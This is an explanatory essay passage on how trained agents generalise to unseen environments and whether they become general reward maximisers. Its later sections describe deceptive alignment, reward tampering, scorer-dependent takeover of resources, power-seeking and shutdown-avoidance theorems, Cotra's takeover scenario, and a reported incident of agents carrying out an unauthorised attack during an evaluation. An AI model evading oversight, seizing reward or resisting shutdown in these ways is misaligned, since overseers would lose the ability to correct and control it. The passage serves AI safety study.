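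The form of the reward also affects what the robot does after its first delivery. If it earns a point for every crate and there is no penalty for effort, the best policy keeps delivering until the episode ends. If it earns a point only for the first crate, all later behaviour is equally good, so training doesn't determine what the robot does next. Adding a penalty for each later step would teach it to stop. An observer could describe the robot in all three cases as having the goal of delivering crates.

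Shah and colleagues observed an agent learning restraint from its rewards. It earned points by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left. Its weights kept changing, so it was learning from long experience, not adapting within an episode. At first, chopping faster always earned more reward, and the agent became skilled enough to destroy almost all the trees. After a long period with hardly any reward, it learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained and to chop readily when there were seven or more. In other runs, the researchers changed the rules so that trees could not grow back once all were gone. The agent cut down every tree and then had no further rewards to learn restraint from.

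## How broadly trained agents behave in new environments

Researchers use the word "unseen" for several kinds of novelty. A robot trained to deliver crates might face a new level, where the crate starts in a new place; a new rule, such as a floor more slippery than any in training; or a new kind of goal, such as stacking the crates. The agent's input also matters, because an agent given a description of the goal can do well without finding out for itself what counts as success.

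### Generated worlds with a stated goal

Experimenters usually generate large numbers of environments with a program. *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates machine learning research tasks, explains that this allows agents to generalise over a whole distribution of levels instead of fitting the particular levels they saw.

The largest early test was DeepMind's *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), which trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D world with ramps, coloured floors and movable objects in four shapes and three colours. A program generates the landscape and builds each goal from simple relations such as "near", "on", "holding" and "seeing". For example, an agent might have to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent earns 1 point for every time step in which its goal is met. It receives a description of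 the goal but never observes the reward, so it has to recognise success by comparing the description with what it sees.

The researchers tested the agents on 11,746 generated tasks and 42 hand-designed ones, none of which appeared in training. The generated tasks had new levels, and their goals combined familiar relations in new ways. The training generator could produce many of the hand-designed tasks, which included versions of Hide and Seek and Capture the Flag, only extremely rarely or not at all. But even these used the same relations and objects, so none of them introduced a new kind of goal the way stacking would for the crate robot.

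The final agent scored some reward in 95 per cent of the generated tasks, though a single successful time step was enough to count. According to Stooke and colleagues, a person could not have solved the other tasks either. Most of them required the agent to make an uncooperative player hold an object or stand on a particular floor. For a stricter test, the researchers compared the agent's scores with the best result they could get from a mixture of their trained agents. The final agent reached at least 82 per cent of that level in nine tenths of the games, and 112 per cent in the median game. These figures don't show how close the agent was to optimal, because the standard came from other trained agents.

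The agent's behaviour in the hand-designed tasks was resourceful but uneven. In one task, it earned points as long as a sphere was neither in its hands nor at the bottom of a slope. At an earlier stage of training, the agent lifted the sphere and dropped it, scoring only while it fell. The final agent threw the sphere up the slope and often trapped it against a wall with its body. In a game modelled on rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always went for the yellow sphere. The final agent earned points by taking that sphere from the opponent, but it did not seek out the purple sphere, which beats yellow. Stooke and colleagues describe the agent's habits as generally applicable rather than optimal for any specific task.

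They also report that reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of tasks did not succeed. Their program kept changing the training tasks in response to the agent's performance, and removing this adjustment lowered performance by about 65 per cent on their measure for the weaker games. The theory of Bayes-optimal policies treats the training mixture as the prior, but this mixture changed throughout training, so it does not correspond to any single prior.

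### Hidden rules

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team then trained agents that also had to discover the rules of their world. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, a transformer that the team trained in an extended version of XLand, which adds rules for what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close, a purple cube might replace them both. A task can hide some or all of these rules. The agent receives its goal, observes its reward and makes several attempts at the same task, keeping its memory between them.

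The team tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks generated from the training distribution and 58 hand-written tasks. In the single-player test, it improved with more attempts on over 80 per cent of the generated tasks. Its scores continued to rise with up to 13 attempts, although training had never included more than six. In one hand-written task, the agent tried different pairs of objects until it found the solution or reached a dead end. On later attempts, it repeated the successful combination more quickly.

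On 30 of the hand-written tasks, AdA's scores rose with practice about as fast as those of human players, although the players reported lag that may have lowered their scores. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. One of them, Spacer Tool, requires the player to use one object as a tool to move another, a situation the team notes is extremely rare in XLand. AdA had trained with the objects and the physics but had hardly ever needed to combine them in this way. It seems to have failed because it had too little practice with such situations, and its general skill at experimenting did not make up for that.

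To test the effect of variety, the team trained the same networks on a pool of 200 million tasks and on one of 25 billion. The larger pool raised test scores, especially for the larger network. The team infers that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a small pool. This agrees with the regression experiments, in which a larger transformer needed more training tasks before it generalised. If so, even 200 million tasks can be a small pool when the network is large and the tasks resemble one another.

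How well AdA adapted also depended on its network and training tasks. Networks that could look back over stored memories adapted, while an ordinary recurrent network barely did. AdA learned far better when the program selected tasks at the edge of AdA's abilities than when it drew tasks uniformly. As in the earlier project, the developers did not train on a fixed mixture of tasks, so nobody can calculate the Bayes-optimal policy and compare AdA's behaviour with it.

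### New task types made of familiar parts

*Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a later test of transfer between types of task in Minigrid, a collection of small grid worlds. A transformer was trained on six task types and tested on four others. In four of the training types, the agent had to get past walls or lava to reach a green square. In the other two, it had to fetch a key and open a door, and in one of these it also had to move a ball out of the way and pick up an object behind the door.

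The transformer learned by imitation. The researchers trained ordinary agents on individual tasks, recorded their behaviour at 40 stages from clumsy to skilled, and trained the transformer to predict the next action in these records. In a new task, it continued the pattern of improvement from one episode to the next while its weights stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues added a second prediction, the return that the agent could currently expect, and included it in the history for later steps. Because the transformer was learning to reproduce the progress of other learners, even perfect imitation would not produce a Bayes-optimal policy.

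The following table gives the results on the new types, with and without the added predictions. The highest possible return is 1.

| New task type | What changed | Success, without | Return, without | Success, with | Return, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger lava crossing | More lava, larger room | 100% | 0.64 | 100% | 0.81 |
| Small key-and-door room | Open a door, then reach the green square | 90% | 0.45 | 100% | 0.76 |
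| Large key-and-door room | The same in a larger room | 100% | 0.44 | 100% | 0.63 |
| Four connected rooms | Start and green square in random rooms | 75% | 0.11 | 65% | 0.19 |

By comparison, models trained with the added predictions on a single task type averaged between 0.90 and 0.97 on new layouts of that type. The lava crossing is a harder version of a training task. The key-and-door rooms combine two skills taught separately in training. Tong and colleagues expect this kind of transfer when an agent can break a new task into familiar steps.

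The results were by far the weakest on the task with four rooms, although it contained no unfamiliar objects. The agent had to search for the green square, which could be in any room. The experiment does not show whether the agent searched poorly or had learned to prefer certain places, like the agent that ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. All ten task types shared one observation format, and all four new ones ended at a green square, as most of the training types did. Zhang and colleagues leave tests across families of environments that differ more to future work.

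### New vehicles and new physics

In other experiments, the goal stays the same and only the dynamics change. Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, trained a policy to drive cars in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. They ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their mass, dimensions, drive train and other features were, then trained the policy on the more typical 80 per cent and tested it on the remaining 100 or so.

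SPARC trains two policies at the same time. The first receives data about the car and learns by reinforcement learning. The second receives recent observations and actions instead, and learns to infer the first policy's internal summary of the car data from these. Only the second policy drives in the test, so it has to infer how the car handles by driving it.

Another policy received the car data in both training and the test. The table divides lap times by those of the game's built-in driver, so lower is better. An unfinished lap counts as 2.

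| Track | Policy | Typical cars | Unusual cars | Unusual cars that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Valley | SPARC | 1.000 | 1.049 | 98.1% |
| Grand Valley | Given the car data | 0.988 | 1.135 | 90.9% |
| Nürburgring | SPARC | 1.025 | 1.120 | 89.0% |
| Nürburgring | Given the car data | 0.980 | 1.118 | 89.6% |
| Catalunya Rallycross | SPARC | 0.943 | 0.963 | 100% |
| Catalunya Rallycross | Given the car data | 0.928 | 1.135 | 85.3% |

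With typical cars, the policy that had the car's specifications was faster than SPARC on every track. With unusual cars, it was clearly worse on two tracks and about equal on the third. Knowing the task can't make an optimal policy worse, but this network had never had to respond to such extreme values. It resembles the robot zookeeper that could read the maps of its training zoos but not new ones. An unfamiliar car's response to steering and braking was apparently easier to interpret than its specifications.

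Memory did not always help. On the rallycross track, a policy that received only its current observation drove the unusual cars slightly faster than SPARC, and also finished every lap. At Grand Valley, a policy trained directly on its recent history did worse with unusual cars than one without history. The results from Grooten and colleagues therefore support one way of learning to use history rather than memory in general.

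Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) found a similar problem with policies that could read a physical property directly in *Dynamic Context Scheduling*. They varied the length of a balancing pole and the position of a load on a walking robot or a racing car, then tested the policies on values inside and outside the training range. Under ordinary training, the walking policy that could read the load's position scored 31, while one that could not scored 92. When the load moved during training episodes, the best policy that could read its position scored 151.

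In the racing task, policies that received the load's position as input failed under both kinds of training. For policies without that input, moving the load during training raised the score from 104 to 592. Mráz and Biedenkapp tried many patterns of movement and chose the best using the same scores they report, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. They also found that moving the load did not lead agents to visit a wider range of states, although the policies generalised better, so counting the states an agent visited in training is not enough to predict how it will behave elsewhere.

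Hiding a property of the environment from a policy works only if the same behavior suits every value of that property. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) illustrates this limit with two actions and a hidden binary setting that determines which action earns a point. If both settings are equally common, a policy that cannot tell which setting it is in earns the point half the time, whichever action it takes. If it had a memory and could see the reward, it would learn after one attempt which action earns the point.

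### What counts as new for a language model

For XLand and Minigrid, researchers can state which tasks the training program could generate. This is much harder for a language model, because its pretraining text describes an enormous range of games, programs, procedures and human aims, and there is no agreed way to divide that text into tasks. A game may be absent from the model's reinforcement learning even though its rules, discussions of it or its source code were in the pretraining text. When researchers call an environment unseen by a language model, they can usually show only that it was missing from the training stage they ran themselves.

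The objective also tends to be in the prompt. *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (2025) cites studies in which reinforcement learning helped language models adapt to tools and tasks absent from that training. An unfamiliar tool is a new rule, but it normally comes with a description the model can read, whereas an agent has to recognise an unannounced rule change from its own failures. This difference may help reconcile the favourable results with the argument in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* that performance often collapses when the rules change.

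In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained language models specifically to learn about an environment while working in it. The model solves a series of different tasks in the same environment and, after each one, updates a written note that it receives with the next task. The training algorithm credits each task and each note with the rewards that follow, so the model can be rewarded for gathering information that helps with later tasks. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the agent repeatedly attempted a single problem.

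The simplest environment is a grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. It can see the map and the goal, but it doesn't know which of its four actions moves it up, down, left or right. The assignment is random in each environment and stays fixed for the whole series. If three of the four neighbouring squares are holes, the first move fails 75 per cent of the time however well the agent plans.

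During training, the success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, rose from 18 to 45 per cent on the first task in a series and from 28 to 76 per cent on the fourth. The gap between the two tasks grew from 10 to 31 percentage points, so the model had learned to collect and use information as well as to play the game better. Chen and colleagues found similar results on larger maps and in series of eight tasks, each a new level of the same game.

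The model improved in two environments that were absent from its reinforcement learning. In one, it had to find out which invented elements combine to produce a target element. In the other, it had to manage files through a simulated computer terminal. Because the first task requires discovering new rules, the result is some evidence that training in one environment can improve learning in another, although the prompt still states which element to make.

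The terminal result is harder to interpret. The model did no better on later tasks in a series than on early ones, probably because the tasks were mostly unrelated. Its improvement therefore cannot have come from carrying information between tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the learned skill may also help within a single task, but they caution that training might have taught the model something simpler, such as keeping to the required answer format. In the terminal environment, an answer without the proper markers ends the episode immediately.

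The researchers then trained a 27-billion-parameter model on three other kinds of problem: identifying the equation behind a physical process, controlling a noisy system, and finding routes across a grid that keep hidden penalties low. It clearly outperformed Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model of the same size, and came close to Qwen3.8-Max. The test environments came from the same three domains with different settings, so this again tested the model on new levels. For the comparison, the researchers turned off extended reasoning in Qwen3.8-27B and set it to low in Qwen3.8-Max.

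Before this training, the 27-billion-parameter model did better on the first route-finding task than on later ones. The map of known costs and its own notes made the model perform worse. Broad pretraining was evidently not enough to teach it to use what it had learned in this environment.

### When an uneven mixture teaches a habit

Chen and colleagues also analyse how the balance of training tasks affects whether a policy uses the information in front of it. Their proof concerns a choice between two actions. In the first kind of task, action 1 earns 0.6 points and action 2 earns 0.4. In the second kind, the payoffs are reversed. The policy receives both payoffs before it chooses, so it only has to pick the larger one. It chooses action 1 with probability

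P(action 1) = σ(w₁z₁ − w₂z₂ + b₁ − b₂)

where z₁ and z₂ are the payoffs of the two actions. The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how strongly the policy responds to the payoffs, while b₁ and b₂ express a preference for one action regardless of them. The function σ turns the number in brackets, called the log-odds, into a probability. All four parameters start at zero, and a basic reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts them.

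If the two kinds of task are equally common, the policy learns to rely on the payoffs alone. Suppose instead that the first kind makes up 80 per cent of training. The payoffs (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) are almost the same input to the policy, so an update that raises the log-odds of action 1 by 1 in the first kind of task also raises them by about 0.98 in the second. The more common task therefore dominates early training, and the policy starts to favour action 1 in both kinds of task.

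A policy that always takes action 1 averages 0.8 · 0.6 + 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.56 points, only 0.04 less than the best policy. If all deployment tasks were of the second kind, this policy would earn 0.4 points per task instead of the possible 0.6.

With unlimited training, the policy eventually loses this habit, because its weights keep growing until it chooses correctly in both kinds of task. This can take a very long time. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, can prevent the weights from growing enough. In calculations with weight decay, the policies strongly favoured one action in both kinds of task when the more common kind made up 70 per cent or more of training. At 60 per cent, the effect was slight.

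A Bayesian prior doesn't explain this habit. The payoffs reveal the task completely, so a Bayes-optimal policy would choose correctly however rare the second kind was, as long as it occurred at all. Without weight decay, the habit persists because training takes so long to reach the best policy. With weight decay, training also no longer maximises average return alone. A language model has far more parameters and may tell similar situations apart more easily, so the proof shows a possible problem but not how serious it is in practice.

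Methods for generating tasks can also create an imbalance. *Endless Terminals* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model writes terminal tasks and tests that check the results. OpenAI's o3 then attempts each task 16 times, and the pipeline discards any task o3 never solves. This removes impossible and underspecified tasks, which provide a poor training signal, but also valid tasks that are too hard for o3. An agent trained only on the remaining tasks gets no practice in recognising when a request is impossible or when it needs to ask what the user wants.

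### Games with no stated goal

In most of these experiments, the agent either receives a description of its goal or pursues one that stays much the same. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests something closer to goal inference. It consists of interactive games in which the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. According to the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of its environments, while the best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent at the time of release. (That figure is for Claude Opus 4.6 and comes from a revision in April.)

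Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent (ARC Prize Foundation, *Claude Opus 5*, July 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026). It scored 99.9 per cent on a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. Only the score on the standard harness should be compared with other models' scores.

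The increase is strong evidence that language-model agents can pursue goals their prompts don't spell out, since a model that needed the goal described would have little chance in these games. The difference between the two harnesses also suggests that many of the remaining failures did not come from an inability to infer goals. A policy adapts through its history, so whether the model uses what it has discovered can depend on how the software stores and presents that history.

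Wider training coverage could still explain much of the gain. Pretraining text describes many games, and people design games around a limited range of aims, such as reaching a place, matching a pattern or collecting objects. Developers could also have trained models on similar games after the benchmark's release. The scores alone are not enough to determine whether they did, or how much it would have helped.

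In the Bayesian account, goal inference depends on coverage, because a broader prior lets a policy infer goals in more situations. For example, a model could succeed in a new game because it has learned what kinds of goals game designers tend to choose. This ability would be useful and fairly general, but it might not extend to situations where the goal is unlike those in games, or where nobody has defined winning.

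More informative experiments would control what the model had practised. Developers could train two copies of a model, leave all interactive games out of one copy's reinforcement learning, and compare their scores. Pretraining would still complicate this comparison, because it would expose both copies to text about games. Developers could also test games in which a familiar cue is misleading, such as a key that the player should leave alone. If a model changed its aim in response to the conflict, that would be better evidence of goal inference than another high score on games with conventional aims.

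Evidence from outside games is less controlled. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated agents that carried out an unauthorised attack during an evaluation. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), concluded that the agents seemed to be driven mainly by a wish to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This suggests that agents can look for information about what earns a score, even by means that their developers did not intend. It cannot show that they would look for a goal in any situation, because an evaluation with a scorer closely resembles the tasks on which developers train such agents. One incident is also not enough to tell whether the behaviour came from reinforcement learning, pretraining or the particular set-up.

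## Whether the argument shows that trained policies become general maximisers

The alarming argument has four premises:

1. Training on a broad mixture of tasks favours policies that learn about their task as they act.
2. Better optimisation brings these policies closer to the Bayes-optimal one.
3. The Bayes-optimal policy works out what earns reward and maximises it.
4. Deployment puts the policy into new situations, where it has more options than in training.

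The conclusion is that the policy will also maximise in situations that training did not reach, perhaps against its designers' wishes. Critics reply that optimality constrains a policy only in situations that training did reach. They add that reward can shape a policy without making it seek reward, and that the optimal policy is modest if developers reward modest work.

### Learned search and control over reward

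In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) examine when training produces a policy that is itself an optimiser. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible plans or actions for those that score well by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search. They thought the closest work at the time to producing a learned optimiser was the meta-learning experiments of Wang and colleagues and of Duan and colleagues.

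Their argument for why variety favours learned search uses a simple model. An environment has N variants, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a fixed amount P of optimisation to spend, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. It can spend f(x) on producing a policy that does x bits of search for itself in whichever variant it meets, and divide the rest among the N variants. The total for each variant is then

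(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 variants, the best x is 5, which raises the total only from 1,000 to 1,002.5. With 100 variants, the best x is 50, which raises the total from 100 to 125. With 200 variants, the best x is 100, which uses all of P for learned search and doubles the total from 50 to 100.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model relies on questionable simplifications. Real training tasks share many skills, so practice on one also helps with others, which reduces the advantage of search. They also note that gradual training may never reach a policy that searches, and that a penalty on computing time would favour ready-made heuristics over search.

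The model supports the first premise, but Bayes-optimality concerns only what a policy does, not how it works. A simple rule can be Bayes-optimal without any search, and a policy that searches well can fail to be Bayes-optimal because it pursues the wrong goal.

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022) describes how a policy could come to maximise the score itself. In its scenario, a company trains a single model on a wide variety of tasks, with rewards that depend largely on human judgement. The judges sometimes make mistakes, and a model that recognises and exploits them gets more reward than one that is always honest. This step agrees with the theory, because scoring errors are part of the reward in the training mixture and a Bayes-optimal policy exploits any it can recognise.

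During training, such exploitation might mean flattering the judges or hiding a flaw. After deployment, many copies of the model do research faster than people can follow. Once the copies are powerful enough, they can get more reward by seizing control of whatever determines it than by continuing to satisfy people. Cotra emphasises that a takeover would result from the model generalising well, because it would be applying what it learned in training to a new setting.

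The scenario explicitly assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training scales to models capable of defeating humanity, and that developers take only basic safety measures. In the scenario, training also continues after deployment, so the model still has a reward to seize, which a policy with frozen weights might not have. Cotra thinks a model with other motives would probably seek control too, since most aims are easier to pursue without human interference.

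In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that receives a large reward when something in the world satisfies us. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied us, and no observation can refute this.

The crate robot could be uncertain whether delivered crates or the reward signal is what counts. If the two always went together in training, Bayes' rule leaves the relative probabilities of these hypotheses at their prior values. Suppose a delivery is worth 1 point under both hypotheses, while tampering with the scorer is worth 10 points if the signal is what counts and nothing otherwise. Tampering then has the higher expected value whenever the signal hypothesis has a probability above one tenth, so the robot can choose to tamper even if it considers that hypothesis probably false.

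Cohen and his co-authors analyse agents that plan towards a learned goal in an unknown environment. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, they conclude, under several assumptions, that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy. Their analysis applies to a trained policy only if training has produced this kind of planning.

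### Whether a policy seeks the reward that shaped it

A policy can be Bayes-optimal without representing reward or preferring it to the things that usually accompany it. Turner (2022) bases an objection on this in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, and he expects most trained agents not to meet that definition.

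His example is a robot that people reward by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens whatever led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn what the button does, but training has never strengthened a tendency to press it. A robot that wants a tidy room also has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would train it to care about something else.

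Turner argues that training for high reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, so it need not produce policies that want reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects equally. He also cites evolution, which selected for passing on genes but did not produce people who care mainly about that.

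Turner's argument fits the optimality theorem well, because if the reward button was never accessible in training, what a policy would do with an accessible one has no effect on its training score. But the argument covers only model-free policy-gradient methods. Turner also concedes that a broad curriculum may favour thinking about reward. If there are 1,000 equally common kinds of task, training strengthens a habit specific to one kind in only a thousandth of the episodes, whereas working out what the scorer will accept can help in all of them.

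This concession matters because the alarming argument assumes a broad curriculum. But it does not settle the question, since following instructions can also help in every task. Training favours working out what the scorer will accept over following instructions only if the two sometimes conflict and the scorer then rewards behaviour that departs from the instructions, as in Cotra's scenario.

Others dispute how narrow the exceptions are. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and it asks for proofs or experiments showing when this is true. Language models may be one such exception. Their pretraining text describes rewards and graders, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about reward that they already have. But their behaviour in training may not show whether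 reward itself is their goal.

Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* (December 2025) argues that we should expect a model to have motivations that make it behave in ways that cause training to select those motivations. Seeking reward meets this condition, but so do a collection of context-dependent habits and almost any long-term goal that the model serves by performing well in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

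Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) regards reward-seeking as plausible because it is a simple goal that requires no extra intermediate reasoning. Several related motivations are plausible for the same reasons. A policy with a high training score could therefore be the general maximiser that the alarming argument describes, or it could have a much less ambitious goal.

### Modest work and missing opportunities

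Bayes-optimality doesn't imply boundless ambition. Whether it implies restraint depends on why the policy was restrained in training.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for repairing a program. It succeeds 90 per cent of the time if it works only with its own files, and 97 per cent of the time if it also takes over a colleague's idle computer to run more tests. The table gives the average points under three kinds of training.

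| Training | Own files only | Takes over the computer | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other computer is available | 0.90 | – | Neither |
| A computer is available, and the scorer deducts 0.2 for taking it | 0.90 | 0.77 | Restraint |
| A computer is available, and the scorer ignores the takeover | 0.90 | 0.97 | Takeover |

All three kinds of training reward a small, bounded job, but only the second teaches restraint. In the first, every agent looks restrained because it never has the opportunity to act otherwise. The reassuring argument is sound for the second kind. The alarming argument gets most of its support from the first, because agents may have options in deployment that they lacked in training.

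A deduction works only if the scorer detects the takeover. If it detects fewer than 35 per cent of takeovers, taking the computer scores higher on average than leaving it alone. If something in the history reveals whether the scorer is watching, the best policy takes the computer only when the scorer is not watching.

Developers could also try to limit search outside the intended domain. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it might be desirable for a system to be strongly optimised for its work within a limited domain but not to optimise in an open-ended way in new environments. One possible approach is to do most of the optimisation during training, so that the finished policy consists of well-tuned habits and does little search.

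Cotra expects commercial pressure to work against this kind of restraint. A company that wants a model to advance science will train it to plan far ahead and to find solutions its designers would not have found. Such training need not remove every limit, but it makes it harder for developers to foresee which methods they should penalise.

### Shutdown in a situation unlike training

If training leaves many possible goals open, we can ask what most of them would lead an agent to do in a new situation. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and proves that, in many environments, optimal policies for most reward functions tend to seek it. This often holds in environments where someone can shut the agent down. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to many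 decision procedures that are not optimal, provided they are retargetable, which roughly means that changing a procedure's goal can redirect its choices.

These results cover reward functions in general, but training makes some goals much more likely than others. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore consider only the "training-compatible goal set", the goals for which the agent's actions are optimal in every state it visited during training. For the agent that ran past the coin, the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar then assume that training gives the agent a random goal from the set.

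In the new situation, one action shuts the agent down and the others let it continue. Suppose continuing lets the agent reach three rooms and stay in any of them. It can collect a room's reward repeatedly but can enter the shutdown state only once. A goal can therefore favour shutdown only if it gives the shutdown state a higher reward than any room.

Swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and the first room gives a new goal that favours going to that room. The new goal still fits the training data, because neither state occurred in training. The same swap works for the other two rooms. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that favour avoiding it, so at least three quarters of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. With n such rooms, the share is at least n/(n + 1).

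The true share can be much higher. Suppose each reward is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Staying in a room for good is then worth ten times a single visit, so shutdown is best only if its reward is more than ten times that of the best room. The probability of this is 1 in 4,000.

An agent that picked one of the four actions at random would avoid shutdown three times out of four, so avoiding shutdown once is weak evidence of goal-directed behaviour. If shutdown were available at every step, a random agent would take four steps on average to choose it, while an agent whose goal was to stay in a room would keep avoiding it.

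Krakovna and Kramar assume that rewards are never negative, one of several simplifying assumptions they call for future work to relax. If the learned goal includes a penalty of 0.04 points per step, like the one in the mazes of Duan and colleagues, shutdown can be preferable to staying in a room that gives less reward per step than the penalty takes away. Training on tasks that end on completion and penalise wasted time could produce such a goal.

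The assumption of a random goal is also doubtful. In Brown and Young's experiments, agents extended their existing preferences to similar objects fairly consistently. If developers have trained an agent to comply with requests to stop in many settings, it may learn a goal that favours compliance in new settings too. Krakovna and Kramar's proof largely excludes such similarities, because it assumes that none of the training states can be reached from the new situation.

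The theorem therefore needs an assumption beyond Bayes-optimality, namely that the agent has learned a goal and acts optimally for it. A policy made of separate habits could have the same training score without satisfying that assumption.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that such results have limited predictive value even for agents with definite goals. We often cannot rank the available options by how much power they bring, so a general tendency to seek power does not tell us which option an agent will choose. The prediction is more informative when an agent has a chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power. Such theory therefore tells us more about the extreme case in Cotra's scenario, which experimenters cannot safely reproduce, than about ordinary jobs.

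### Danger without universal coverage

An agent could do serious harm without mastering every possible situation. Skill with computers and the ability to persuade people could be enough, and developers have commercial reasons to train both. The agents that METR investigated carried out an unauthorised attack in a setting quite similar to their training. Showing that no training mixture is universal therefore gives little reassurance about such cases.

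It gives more reassurance about long plans in unfamiliar circumstances. If a plan needs 50 steps and the agent has a 95 per cent chance of completing each one, the plan succeeds only about 8 per cent of the time. People who are more worried can reply that agents recover from mistakes and that many copies can try. With 30 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 91 per cent. But copies of one policy have the same gaps in their training, so their failures would not be independent, and people might intervene after the first attempt.

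In environments outside the training mixture, an agent may be clumsy, or it may competently do the wrong thing, as in cases of goal misgeneralization. Customers will probably notice clumsiness early and stop using the agent for that work, so the failures that remain in long-term use may be disproportionately competent ones.

The second premise, that better training brings a policy closer to the optimum, also has mixed implications, because longer training can either fit a policy more narrowly to its training mixture or improve its general skills. As in the regression experiments, the result depends on the tasks and the network.

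Near-optimal behaviour also does not reveal the objective behind it. Hubinger and colleagues describe three ways a learned optimiser could come to score well after extensive training on diverse tasks. It could adopt the training objective as its own, adopt the aim of satisfying whatever the training objective is, or keep a different objective and perform well only to avoid modification. They call the third case deceptive alignment. Further training would then have little effect on the hidden objective, because that objective would hardly influence the score any more.

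Deception of this kind requires the policy to expect that the threat of modification will end. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it could expect this from the start, since a Bayesian prior should always give some probability to a fact eventually changing. But a prior identical to the training mixture would give no probability to the threat ending, because every episode in the mixture is a training episode. A maze policy trained from scratch would have no obvious source for the expectation, but a language model could get it from text about how companies train and deploy AI.

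If a policy did have this expectation, the change to deployment could trigger new behaviour. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that misaligned policies would follow human preferences only while they predicted that supervisors would penalise them for not doing so. Once they detected the shift to deployment, they would seek power more directly, possibly with new strategies.

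A policy that starts with modest aims may also change during use. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that selfish but unambitious motivations could develop into coordinated, long-term misalignment as copies communicate through shared context and other channels. In the Bayesian account, these exchanges could give a policy a history unlike any in training, even if each individual task was familiar.

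### Broadening the training mixture

If the dangerous situations are outside the training mixture, developers could add them. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes training models on the high-stakes decisions that worry safety researchers. In one example, a user argues persuasively that the model should copy its weights out of the developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model finds that it could influence people so that the world runs in ways almost everyone would prefer.

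The proposal recommends varying both the kinds of decision and the surrounding details, so that the model learns what matters in these scenarios and not their typical wording. These scenarios could make up a small share of training. Li and Teng's bound for predictors gives this some support, since giving the chosen family of tasks even a 1 per cent share of training greatly tightened the limit on error in that family.

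However, breadth may also increase competence. In the model from Hubinger and colleagues, diversity makes learned search worthwhile, and they suggest restricting each system to a narrow range of tasks instead. Many specialised services might together provide the abilities of a general system. Cotra similarly argues that the risk of takeover grows as models get better at generalising, even though better generalisation solves many everyday safety problems.

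The objection is weaker when developers add new decisions without adding much new skill. A model that can already operate a computer learns little about copying files from practising when to refuse. Scenarios that require it to plan the copying in detail, or to predict how people would try to stop it, would teach it much more. Developers can therefore control part of the trade-off by choosing what the model has to do in each scenario.

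Another problem is that training on goals may conflict with the rest of training. The proposal's extreme example is a system trained to seek power ruthlessly and to reason well, then trained at the last stage to describe itself as a helpful assistant that would never seek power. A system that reasons well might conclude that this description is wrong. The effects of training on goals are more likely to last if the ordinary tasks reward the same behaviour.

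Broadening the training mixture also moves its boundary without removing it. Suppose 1 per cent of episodes offer a chance to escape, with 1 point for refusing and nothing for accepting. Training can correct a policy that always accepts, because it loses an average of 0.01 points per episode, but a policy that refuses only in scenarios resembling those in training loses nothing during training.

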